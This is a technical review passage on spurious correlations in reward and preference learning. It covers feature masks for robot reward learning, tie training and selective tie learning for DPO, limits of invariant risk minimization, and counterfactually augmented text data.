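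For the real-robot test, two experts guided the arm by hand to produce 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories and measured its *regret*, the true reward lost by not choosing the best one. Compared with the unmasked baseline, regret was 59.4% lower with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's. Errors in GPT-4o's masks therefore raised regret by about 36% (55.2 against 40.6, with the baseline set to 100). Masked rewards also changed less when the researchers disturbed irrelevant numbers, as expected, because the penalty trains for this.

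### When the instruction is vague

People often say only "Stay away" and expect the listener to know what they mean. Hwang and colleagues borrow ALGAE's comparison to clarify such instructions. They give GPT-5 the vague instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask for a clearer instruction that explains how the demonstration differs from the shortest path. If the arm swung wide of the laptop, the answer should be "Stay away from the laptop." ALGAE instead compares the demonstration with the best trajectory under the current reward, so the differences exclude anything the reward already explains. A shortest path is simpler to compute but doesn't have this advantage.

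The test covered six simple preferences, staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The vague instructions left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The quality of the resulting masks was as follows:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
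| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that really are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask keeps, and F1 combines the two. With clear instructions, the masks kept every relevant number, and about a fifth of what they kept was irrelevant. Keeping an irrelevant number is safer than marking a relevant one irrelevant. The irrelevant number can still mislead the reward, but only as much as it would have without a mask. When a relevant number is marked irrelevant, the penalty discourages the reward from depending on something the person cares about.

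Clarification improved precision a good deal. Hwang and colleagues say that it improved every measure, but recall fell slightly, from 0.910 to 0.882, a difference that could be chance. The rewards trained on clarified instructions generalised better to new preferences, and with masks they did 21.4% better than the baseline trained on vague instructions. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate run, which a robot in a home couldn't identify.

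A demonstration can also leave it unclear what the person meant. If the laptop and the person are on the same side of the table, a path that moves away from one also moves away from the other. GPT-5 may then return two instructions, and the robot trains on both. When this happens, the correlation in the demonstration carries over into the clarified language, and the mask protects the wrong feature along with the right one.

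The prompts also contain more human knowledge than the phrase "common sense" suggests. They include a hint to use horizontal distance for bulky objects such as a person, and an explanation of which axis of the hand points upwards. Someone had to work these out for this robot and this table. One sample mask in the paper, given with instructions such as staying close to the table, keeps the hand's horizontal position and drops its height. The sample may only illustrate the output format, but if it were used for that instruction, it would hide the hand's height, which is the coordinate that matters most.

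### Turning one answer into a tied pair

A language model's reward takes text as input, so there is no short list of numbers to mask. Researchers can instead state what is irrelevant by editing the text. They take an answer, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the number of emojis, and label the two versions a *tie* to show the learner that they are equally good.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory of training on ties for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's reward is the change in its log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant. DPO fits these rewards to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula doesn't allow for ties, so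 Moya and colleagues pick the winner of each tied pair at random and add the pair to the ordinary data, leaving the rest of the training unchanged.

Random winners drive the weight on a feature towards zero and then leave it there. Suppose a model scores the version with emojis 2 points above the version without. If the emoji version is the random winner, training raises the weight on emojis by only 0.12 of a unit step, because the model already predicted this outcome with 88% confidence. If the plain version wins, training lowers the weight by 0.88 of a step. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the weight falls by 0.38 of a step on average. When the two versions score the same, each outcome moves the weight by half a step in opposite directions, so the average change is zero.

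The two-box example shows why ties resolve the original ambiguity. Choices between a large red box and a small blue one fix only the sum of the size and colour weights, at 2. Suppose the data also include ties between a large red box and a large blue one. These boxes are the same size, so only the colour weight affects the comparison, and the best fit sets it to zero. The size weight must then be 2. A small share of ties is enough in this example because the size weight alone can fit the original choices equally well.

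Ties have less effect when the cue predicts choices better than anything else the learner can use. Take a reward that can use only colour, fitted to data in which people pick the red box 85% of the time. Its weight is 1.73. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties, red wins 76% of the time overall, and the weight falls only to 1.17. Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit for simple models with small reward differences. The weights on the misleading features shrink to at most

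αv / (αv + (1 − α)u)

of their former size, where α is the share of ordinary comparisons, and v and u are the average squared differences in a misleading feature among ordinary pairs and among ties. With a quarter ties and u equal to v, this is 75%. If u is five times v, it is 37.5%. Ties that differ strongly in the misleading feature therefore do more good.

### Hotels with impressive lobbies

Moya and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, which had to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on features such as its price, star rating and distance from a convention centre. In training, better hotels also had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more employees, which the true value ignored. The tests then removed or reversed this pattern. A post about the paper by its researchers, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*,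 gives the results for two kinds of ties, which made up 30% of the data in each case:

| Training data | Pattern as in training | Pattern removed | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the misleading fields | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

As a control, the middle row shows that the extra data can't explain the whole gain. The last row is odd because the model did worst with the pattern removed. A model that still relied on large lobbies should do worst with the pattern reversed, and one that didn't should score about the same on every test set. The test sets therefore probably differ in some other way as well.

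Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the model worse at machine translation and summarisation, a problem that doesn't show up in the hotel task. They avoided this by replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with two well-known extensions of it that give a tie its own probability. So using ties with an unchanged loss function, one of the method's main attractions, may hurt performance outside controlled tests.

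An engineer who knows which feature is misleading can also add comparisons in which the better answer scores lower on that feature, such as a good hotel with a tiny lobby beating a bad one with a grand lobby. Each of these comparisons corrects the model more strongly than a tie does. Ties stop having an effect once the model is indifferent to lobby size, but these comparisons have no natural stopping point, as the post notes, and too many would teach the model to dislike large lobbies.

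### Choosing which ties to use

A tie between two versions that the model already scores equally changes nothing, so many ties waste computation. *Selective Tie Learning* works out which ties help. It first trains a model on ordinary comparisons and then estimates each tie's *influence*, which is how much adding it would reduce the model's reliance on misleading features. Influence depends partly on how strongly the tie pushes the model. This strength is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the model's *margin*, the difference between its rewards for the two versions. It is zero when m is zero, 46% of its maximum when m is 1 and 96% when m is 4. Influence also depends on whether the push is in a useful direction after the rest of the model has adjusted. For some ties it isn't, and adding them increases the reliance on misleading features.

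Calculating the direction takes a lot of computation in a large model, so the paper also tests a shortcut that ranks ties by the size of m and ignores the direction. The shortcut only requires running the model on both versions. The paper proves that this ranking is, on average, the best possible using margins alone if the differences between tied answers follow a certain bell-shaped distribution.

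The experiments used a harder version of the hotel task and a second task based on real answers to risky requests. In the second task the safe answer was always the better one, and in training it usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. The edit for hotels replaced seven misleading fields of the winning profile with those of another hotel, and the edit for emojis deleted every diamond from the safe answer. Each task had 5,000 ordinary comparisons and a pool of 2,000 ties. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after the researchers reversed the misleading pattern:

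| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500, chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500, with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, accuracy on hotels was 30.5%. The ranking that needs less compute did about as well as full influence on hotels and better on emojis. Selection also helped a larger model, Qwen3-4B, but that result comes from a single run. Using the whole pool of emoji ties lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 96.1% to 92.6%.

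High accuracy on reversed data can mislead, because a model that has learned to penalize emojis would also do well there. The paper therefore tests models on data without the pattern, where the 500 selected hotel ties still led to higher accuracy than 500 random ones (92.9% against 85.7%). It also measures the gap between a model's scores for two versions that should tie. When the researchers added the ties by continuing to train the finished model, instead of starting again, accuracy rose but this gap grew, so higher accuracy does not prove that a model has stopped using the cue. On emojis, with the whole pool, accuracy on data without the pattern rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, while the average squared gap rose from 20.7 to 24.7.

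### Ties that nobody designed

All these edits target a feature that the researchers planted. In practice the misleading feature may be unknown, and other ways of producing ties try to address this. The post on tie training suggests having a language model change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or other models check that the quality is the same. Companies could also keep the pairs that annotators call equally good, which the post suggests some companies now throw away. If the pairs differ in enough ways, some will differ in misleading features that nobody has thought of. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a language model to identify the qualities that make an answer good and to edit answers only in those qualities. The method also builds its tied pairs without a list of misleading features.

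According to *Selective Tie Learning*, RRM (Liu et al., 2025) takes two answers written for other prompts and, without rewriting them, labels them a tie for the current prompt. If someone asks how to cook rice, an answer about tax returns and an answer about football are equally useless, even if one is long and well formatted. The reward model should therefore learn that length and formatting alone don't make an answer good.

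These pairs are easy to produce, but they don't meet the condition that the theory of tie training requires. The two versions of a hotel profile have the same price, distance and rating, so a tie between them affects only the misleading features. Answers about tax and football may also differ in accuracy or clarity. A tie between them can reduce the weight on those qualities, even though the person who asked about rice wants both. Nobody has yet compared selection rules on ties of this kind.

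### When the guess is wrong

If a mask or an edit is based on a false claim about what someone wants, the learner can do worse than it would have without that help. Suppose the person wants the red box *because* it is red, and every training pair again shows a large red box and a small blue one. Ordinary training from zero would give size and colour equal weight. A mask that marks colour as irrelevant, or a set of ties between red and blue boxes, gives colour a weight of zero and size a weight of 2, so the robot confidently brings a large blue box. The gentler penalty in Masked IRL does not help, because it lets the data overrule a bad mask only when they contain evidence against it, and here size and colour explain the choices equally well. Correlated cues like these are the main reason to use a mask, but they also leave nothing to correct a wrong one.

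A language model is most likely to be wrong about unusual or personal preferences. Its general knowledge reflects what people usually want, and most people who ask for a storage box don't care about its colour. The mask saves them a lot of teaching, but someone who does care about colour gets a worse robot than they would without the mask, unless their instruction mentions colour.

Edits can fail even when the feature they target is irrelevant, because they may change something else too. Shortening an answer to show that length doesn't matter can remove a step that the reader needs. Selecting ties by their margins makes this risk worse. If a model has learned anything about quality, it will score the damaged answer well below the original, so the pair will have a large margin and rank near the top. Training with random winners would then teach the model that the missing step is unimportant.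 The tests in *Selective Tie Learning* couldn't show this problem, because their edits left the true quality the same by construction.

The people or models that verify a tie can also be fooled. In the discussion below the post on tie training, a commenter describes judges who can tell only which answer looks good after careful inspection, not which one is good. Two answers that tie for such judges may not be equally good. The person who replied concedes that tie training can't take a model beyond the careful judge, though it can reduce reliance on features that impress only a hasty judge.

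One remedy is to show the person the guess before the robot uses it. In a variant of LGA, the language model proposes the relevant features, and the person adds or removes some. Peng and colleagues found that this took much less time than having people write the list themselves, and they recommend it for high-stakes tasks and for personal preferences. In their experiments it performed about as well as the version with no human check, but GPT-4 could mostly work out the relevant features from the instruction, so people had few errors to correct.

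## Whether data alone can show which feature people care about

Invariance methods are meant to spare people the work of naming, explaining or checking features. Whether they can do so depends on what a learner could infer from unlimited data on people's choices. Unlimited data would remove the errors that come from small samples, so resolving any remaining ambiguity would require something other than more data.

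### What unlimited data leave open

Bradley-Terry scores are never unique because, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes, adding the same number to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because the highest-scoring option stays the same, but other ambiguities affect what a robot does. The table assumes the most favourable case, in which the learner has the right model of how people choose.

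| Unlimited data of this kind | What they determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with occasional slips | The difference in reward between the options compared | How features that never come apart share that difference |
| Comparisons without any slips | The order of the options | The size of every gap between them |
| Demonstrations that follow the maximum entropy formula | The difference in reward between trajectories the person could have taken | The reward of other trajectories, and how each trajectory's reward divides among its steps |
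| Perfectly optimal demonstrations | That no available alternative is better | The order of the alternatives |
| Comparisons from several environments | Which features predict choices in the same way in all of them | Whether people value those features, and whether the pattern holds elsewhere |

The size of the gaps between rewards matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person always prefers a full cup of coffee to a half-full one, and a half-full one to a spill. Rewards of 10, 6 and 0 fit these preferences, as do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. A robot can either bring half a cup safely or take a route with a 50% chance of a full cup and a 50% chance of a spill. The risky route has an average reward of 5 under both sets of rewards, so the robot takes the safe route under the first set and the risky one under the second.

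How the total reward is divided among steps matters once the surroundings change. If every recorded trajectory to the table goes through a doorway, and none stops between the doorway and the table, a reward for passing through the doorway gives the same totals as a reward for reaching the table. But a robot trained on the doorway reward has no reason to continue to the table once it can stop partway there.

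### When more comparisons do not remove the cue

Comparisons between large red boxes and small blue ones can't separate size from colour, however many there are. Moya and colleagues prove that adding many pairs in which the cues disagree generally doesn't separate them either. In their model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, DPO gives weight to irrelevant features even with unlimited comparisons from one distribution. The same analysis covers ordinary reward models, and *Selective Tie Learning* builds on this result.

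The proof replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, which is accurate when differences in reward are small. For the boxes, score each choice +1 on size if the person picked the larger box and −1 otherwise, and +1 on colour if they picked the red one and −1 otherwise. Let m_size and m_colour be the averages of these scores. Let r be the average of their product, which is 1 if the larger box is always red and 0 if it is red half the time. Training then settles at

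w_colour = (2/β) · (m_colour − r · m_size) / (1 − r²)

where β is DPO's constant multiplier. The two terms in the numerator correspond to the two mechanisms that Moya and colleagues identify.

They call the first *mean spurious bias*. If size and colour are unrelated (r = 0) but people pick the red box 60% of the time, m_colour is 0.2 and colour gets a positive weight. The second is *correlation leakage*, which can occur even when people pick red and blue equally often. Suppose the larger box is red in 75% of pairs (r = 0.5) and people pick the larger box 70% of the time. Judging by size alone, they would pick the red box 60% of the time. If they pick it only 50% of the time, m_colour is zero, but colour gets a weight of −0.53 (with β = 1) because the learner treats redness as a drawback that offsets the advantage of size.

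Moya and colleagues state that the theorem holds "generically", which means that they set aside cases where the two terms cancel exactly. People who choose by size alone, with random slips, produce this cancellation. Suppose they pick the larger box 88% of the time and the larger box is red in 90% of pairs. Then m_size is 0.76, r is 0.8 and m_colour is 0.608, which is 0.8 × 0.76, so the weight on colour is zero. The full Bradley-Terry fit, without the straight-line approximation, gives the same result. People pick the large box over the small one 88% of the time whether the large box is red and the small one blue or the reverse, so the weights are 2 for size and 0 for colour. The excluded case is the standard assumption about annotators in much of this field, though it may be rare among all mathematically possible datasets.

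*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the post about the paper, therefore goes too far in suggesting that spurious weight remains even if the preference data match true quality perfectly. Whether it remains depends on whether the cue helps predict choices once the learner has accounted for the core features, which are the ones that determine true quality. The cue can help in at least two common ways.

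People may choose for a reason that the learner can't observe. If red boxes tend to be sturdier and people like sturdy boxes, they might pick the large blue box over the small red one only 73% of the time instead of 88%. The best-fitting weights are then 1.5 for size and 0.5 for colour, and more comparisons only make these estimates more precise. The learner may also have the wrong formula for a feature it observes. Someone who needs a box big enough for the toys gains nothing from any extra size. A reward that is linear in size can't express this, so if most boxes that are big enough are red, a bonus for redness improves the fit.

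Even where the terms cancel, training can take a long time to reach that point. The first step from zero moves each weight in proportion to its average score, 0.76 for size and 0.608 for colour, so colour starts with 80% as much weight as size. In the straight-line approximation, the sum of the two weights then approaches its final value nine times as fast as their difference, because the two speeds are proportional to 1 + r and 1 − r. Training that stops early therefore leaves weight on colour. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, where annotators used only the core features, the spurious weights rose above the predicted level and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. They attribute the gap to reward differences too large for the approximation, but slow cancellation would also produce the downward drift.

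Any weight left on a spurious feature does no harm while the data stay the same. With the weights 1.5 and 0.5, and the larger box red in 90% of pairs, colour adds about 0.32 on average to the reward gap in favour of the box people want. If the link between colour and choice reverses, colour subtracts the same amount. Moya and colleagues divide the error after such a change into a part due to limited data and a part due to the change itself. The first part falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, but more comparisons don't reduce the second. In their neural-network experiment, accuracy on data with the misleading correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

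### What the record of environments adds

Invariant risk minimization is meant to overcome this limit by using information about which environment each comparison came from. In the earlier example, it could reject colour only because people picked the red box 90% of the time in one warehouse and 80% in the other. Now suppose they pick the red box 90% of the time in both warehouses and still pick the larger box 75% of the time.

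| Reward uses | Weights (size, colour) | IRM penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | (1.10, 0) | 0 | 1.12 |
| Colour | (0, 2.20) | 0 | 0.65 |
| Both | (1.10, 2.20) | 0 | 0.55 |

All three rewards satisfy the criterion, and the loss is lowest for the one that uses both cues. Ordinary training would learn the same reward. A stronger penalty would not change this, because the penalty is already zero. Adding a hundred more warehouses with the same 90% would not change it either.

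The record of environments is just as necessary as the variation. Take the pooled data from the original two warehouses, in which people pick the larger box 75% of the time and the red box 85% of the time, and suppose someone has lost the labels. Both of the following divisions into equal halves reproduce the pool exactly, provided that within each half the two cues are right or wrong independently of each other:

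| Division | Larger box picked | Red box picked | Cue that IRM keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By warehouse | 75% / 75% | 90% / 80% | Size |
| Another possible division | 90% / 60% | 85% / 85% | Colour |

An algorithm that has to find its own environments could arrive at either division, because the pooled choices don't favour one over the other. Choosing between them requires further information, such as dates or locations, and a reason to think that the cue varies with that information while people's aims don't.

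In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) studied abstract environments of this form, with one stable cue and one variable cue. They prove that any two environments with different correlations are enough, in principle, to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family. That is far fewer environments than Arjovsky and colleagues estimated for linear learners, but the proof assumes that the percentages are known exactly. They also tried three environments in which the percentages were off by at most half a percentage point, as they might be in a finite sample. In that case no useful predictor was exactly invariant, and the strict form of the method learned to predict nothing. A penalty of moderate strength can tolerate such noise, but nobody has a principled way to choose the strength.

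Data from two environments also can't establish with certainty what happens in a third kind that nobody has sampled. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous family of environments in which a learner could observe a quarter of the range and still find an invariance that fails in the rest. They can rule this out if the probabilities change *analytically*, meaning so smoothly that their behaviour over a small range determines their behaviour everywhere. The training data can't confirm this assumption because it concerns unseen environments.

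### When the practical penalty keeps the wrong cue

The practical version of IRM can fail even with enough environments and perfect data. The full criterion requires that, for each value of the learned representation, people's average choice is the same in every environment. The practical penalty checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would improve the fit. Kamath and colleagues show that errors can cancel out in this weaker test.

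Suppose people pick the larger box 90% of the time everywhere, and the red box with a frequency b that varies. Code their choice as +1 or −1. The learner predicts with strength u when both cues favour the same box. When they conflict, it predicts the larger box with strength v. A learner that ignores colour has u = v. For squared error, the test is zero when

(0.1u² + 0.9v² + 0.1u − 0.9v) + b · (0.8u² − 0.8v² − u + v) = 0

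If this holds for two different values of b, both brackets must be zero, and then it holds for every b. The second bracket equals (u − v)(0.8(u + v) − 1), so it is zero if u = v, as intended, but also if u + v = 1.25. In the unintended case, setting the first bracket to zero gives u = 0.956 and v = 0.294, or the reverse. These solutions pass the test in every environment, so adding more environments can't exclude them.

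With people picking the red box 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, the practical method prefers an unintended solution because its training loss is lower:

| Method | u | v | Loss, red picked 80% | Loss, red picked 75% | Loss, red picked 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
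| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical method depends on colour more than ordinary training does, and increasing the penalty makes this worse. All three still favour the larger box when the cues conflict, so here the damage is only to their confidence. A similar failure occurs with the logistic loss, which Bradley-Terry rewards use, when the stable cue is right 95% of the time and the variable cue is right 90% and 80% of the time.

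The problem was milder in neural networks. Kamath and colleagues found that IRM clearly beat ordinary training on the original coloured-digit task, though it fell short of the best invariant predictor. On a version built to match the failure above, the two methods did about equally well. They also report that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its performance on the test data, where the correlation was reversed. A developer who can do that already has data in which the cue fails, so the original result overstates what the training environments alone can provide.

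### Stable features that nobody values

Even if the criterion works perfectly and keeps only features whose link to people's choices never varies, some of those features may have nothing to do with what people want. Suppose people choose boxes by size. Larger boxes of the same material are heavier in every warehouse, so weight could predict people's choices equally well in all of them. A reward for weight would pass the test, but the robot would choose badly once someone stocked large boxes made of light plastic.

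Kamath and colleagues give a formal example in which two features each meet the invariance criterion, but no predictor that combines them does. IRM therefore selects the feature with the lower training loss. One feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the other's loss varies around 0.47. If the variable loss is lower in every training environment, IRM selects that feature, even though it does worse in other environments. The difference in loss is at most 0.03, but the example shows that invariance can leave several candidates with no way to choose the right one.

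A feature can also be a true cause of people's choices without being something they value. Hurried annotators may prefer long answers because length makes an answer look thorough. If this happens in every country and every year, length is a stable cause of their choices, and an ideal invariance method should keep it. Moya and colleagues accept that spurious features can influence annotators, but call them spurious because they *should* not determine what the system does. That judgement doesn't follow from the annotators' choices. Invariance methods select features that explain the labels, so they reproduce any mistake that all the annotators share.

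### Valued features that are not stable

The reverse error occurs when people care about a feature more in some situations than in others. In the second division of the pooled data, people picked the larger box 90% of the time in one half and 60% in the other. Suppose the first half came from a toy warehouse and the second from a letter warehouse, where size matters less. The best weight on size is 2.20 for toys and 0.41 for letters. The criterion does not distinguish this difference from any other, so it drops size and keeps colour.

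Ordinary training on pooled data doesn't solve this problem either. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) simulated people comparing 100 items with ten features each. Each comparison depended on only one feature, which varied with the pair of items. A standard Bradley-Terry model based on all ten features got no more accurate as the number of comparisons rose from 100 to 51,200. People who compare items this way can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single set of scores can reproduce.

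One remedy is to give the reward the context as an input, so that it can learn one weight on size for toys and another for letters. Laguna and colleagues' language-model reward similarly lets the prompt determine how much each concept counts. With this change, size can pass the test if both warehouses store both kinds of goods, because the learner can check whether size matters equally for toys in each. If one warehouse stores only toys and the other only letters, the test no longer works, because the learner can fit a separate weight to every cue in each warehouse. The original colour weights of 2.20 and 1.39 would then pass as well. Kamath and colleagues describe a related result by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) for environments that barely overlap. A predictor can in effect memorise which environment it is in, nearly match IRM on the training environments and still do no better than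 ordinary training on distant ones.

Someone therefore has to decide which differences between environments count as context and which as accidents. Kamath and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about prediction in general, that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about all the environments where the predictor will be used.

### Who chooses the environments

Supporters of invariance can answer many of these objections by designing the environments instead of relying on existing data. Villin and colleagues' learner, for example, chooses the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates. If people pick the red box 90% of the time in both warehouses, a designer can repaint the boxes in one of them. If larger boxes are always heavier, the designer can add some large boxes made of light plastic.

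The most thorough design assigns colours at random. People who care only about size then pick the red box 50% of the time, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives colour a weight of zero without any invariance penalty. Random assignment also has an advantage over a mask or a tie because it doesn't require assuming that colour is irrelevant. If people still pick the red box 60% of the time after the repainting, colour itself affects their choices, and the learner gives it a weight of 0.41. The designer has to suspect that colour might mislead the learner but doesn't have to know whether people care about it.

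That suspicion is still human input about features, though it requires less from people than a relevance label does. A designer who never thinks of colour won't repaint anything, and CRED has the same limit. A commenter on the post about tie training makes a similar complaint about editing data, calling it "somewhat like cheating" to prevent reliance on a correlation by weakening the correlation. One of the researchers replies that ties are an especially easy way to change the data. Varied ties can also reduce reliance on cues that nobody has listed, but someone still has to judge that the two answers in each tie are equally good.

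Naturally varied environments have the same advantage and a similar drawback. Data from many warehouses may expose a false cue that no designer would have thought of. But using the data this way requires assuming that people in all the warehouses want the same thing, so that any difference in their choices reflects an accident of the data. If people pick the larger box 90% of the time in one warehouse and 60% in another, size may be a false cue, or people in the first warehouse may care more about size. The choices fit both explanations, so it takes someone who knows what the boxes are for to decide between them.

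## Which approach holds up when the correlation breaks

Settling this question would take an experiment that trains one learner with human feature feedback and another with an invariance penalty on the same reward-learning task, then tests both when the misleading cue no longer predicts reward. A brief search found no such experiment, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from text and image classification, where researchers have mostly tested the two approaches separately, and it doesn't clearly favor either. Human feedback helped a good deal on one kind of text and hardly at all on another, while invariance penalties helped mainly where someone had built the environments around a known cue.

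### Rewriting reviews by hand

*Sentiment analysis* means deciding whether a text is favourable. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that simple classifiers treat "horror" as a sign of a negative film review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one, although both words describe genre. They paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of reviews while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing else. One worker turned 3 stars into 8, and another made praise sarcastic by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks. A rewritten horror review still contains "horror" but has the opposite label, so the word no longer predicts the label.

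These edits are the reverse of ties, because in effect they change a box's size and keep its colour. If people pick a large red box over a small red one 88% of the time, the weight on size must be 2. Since the original sum of the two weights was also 2, the weight on colour must be 0.

The table gives accuracy for a support vector machine (SVM), here a simple classifier based on word counts, and for BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text.

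| Training reviews | SVM, original / rewritten test reviews | BERT, original / rewritten test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% / 51.0% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% / 54.3% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their rewrites | 83.7% / 87.3% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

The last row has an advantage on the rewritten reviews, because workers wrote the training and test rewrites under the same instructions. Product reviews, business reviews and tweets are a more independent test. With equal numbers of training texts, the mixed set did better in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test set. BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points.

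The rewrites had less effect when originals greatly outnumbered them. Adding 1,700 rewrites to 19,000 originals raised the SVM's accuracy on rewritten reviews from 60.9% to 76.2%, well short of the 87.3% it reached with the small mixed set. Rewriting also took workers about five minutes per review in pilots, and the whole project, including a second task, cost $10,778.

### A possible explanation for the gains

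A year later, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proposed an explanation based on measurement error. In their model, a relevant feature x₁ and an irrelevant one x₂ share a common cause z, and only x₁ affects the outcome y. With every coefficient set to 1 for simplicity,

x₁ = z + u₁,  x₂ = z + u₂,  y = x₁ + u₃

where z and the u's are independent random terms with variance 1. A linear learner that observes x₁ exactly gives it a weight of 1 and gives x₂ zero. If the learner's measurement of x₁ contains noise with variance v, the weights become

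w₁ = 3 / (3 + 2v)  and  w₂ = v / (3 + 2v)

When v is 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2. When v is 4, they are 0.27 and 0.36, so the irrelevant feature gets more weight than the relevant one. More data wouldn't change this. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of a text acts like measurement noise. They also argue that rewriting works because it resembles setting x₁ by hand, which cuts the link between x₂ and the outcome. The same reasoning might explain why swapping colours in the cube tests hurt the plain reward model more when it worked from camera images, since a network has to estimate size from pixels but can read colour directly.

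They tested the idea by replacing words at random. When they replaced the words that people had identified as evidence, an SVM lost about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews. When they replaced all the other words, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp. Words chosen automatically, from the model's own attention, did not show this pattern. (They give the SVM's starting accuracy as 87.8% with 1,700 reviews, which is the 2019 paper's figure for 19,000, so the size of the training set is uncertain.)

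They also compared human rewrites with those of a style-transfer program that flips a review's sentiment. BERT did better with the human ones, by 4.9 to 21.5 points on Amazon reviews and 1.9 to 9.5 on Yelp. This comes closest to a direct comparison of people and automation, but the automated side used 2020 tools and no invariance penalty. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues had a language model write looser rewrites with larger changes, and these beat the human ones in some settings.

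### The same number of unedited examples

The second task in the 2019 project was *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On test pairs whose first sentence workers had edited, BERT scored 64.6% after training on 8,300 pairs that included edited ones, and 44.6% after training on the same number of unedited pairs. On ordinary pairs, training with edits lowered its score by about four points.

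Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, kept the equal training sizes but tested on sentences from ten new sources, and the advantage disappeared. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did no better when trained on 1,700 originals and their edits than on 8,300 unedited pairs. Adding the edits did improve on training with the 1,700 originals alone, so edits are useful when new examples are scarce. But if an edit takes as long as writing a new example, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to collect edits.

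One of their tests added "and false is not true" to every second sentence, which leaves the right answer unchanged. A model trained with edits did worse on this test than one trained on the originals alone. They suspect the edits strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. The 2019 paper's word counts support this explanation, because "no" was among the words workers most often inserted to turn a true statement into a contradiction. Edits were also less varied than new examples, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200.

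Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe a second drawback. Edits reveal the features that editors change, but they can stop a model from learning good features that editors leave alone. If every editor makes a box desirable by enlarging it, sturdiness stays the same within each pair and looks as irrelevant as colour. Rationales that omit a reason cause the same error. Researchers still use the data despite these criticisms. *PairCFR* (2024), for example, trains on the same edited reviews and sentence pairs.

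### Marking the words that matter

Highlighting evidence takes less work than rewriting a text. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) used film reviews in which annotators had marked the words that showed the verdict, and compared ordinary training with two ways of using the marks. One model predicts the marked words as well as the label, much as Nayak and colleagues' reward network predicts tags. The other picks out the likely evidence and then classifies the text from those words alone, which makes the marks a bottleneck. The table gives results for ELECTRA, another pretrained language model, as accuracy for reviews and F1 scores for inference.

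| Test data | No marks | Also predicts marks | Uses only selected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, as in training | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Inference, as in training | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Inference, new sources | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

The marks help on unfamiliar reviews but look useless on familiar film reviews, as earlier work with such models had judged them to be. Across both language models, both methods and five new test sets, marks raised average accuracy in 14 of 20 cases. The bottleneck produced the largest gains on reviews and the largest losses on inference.

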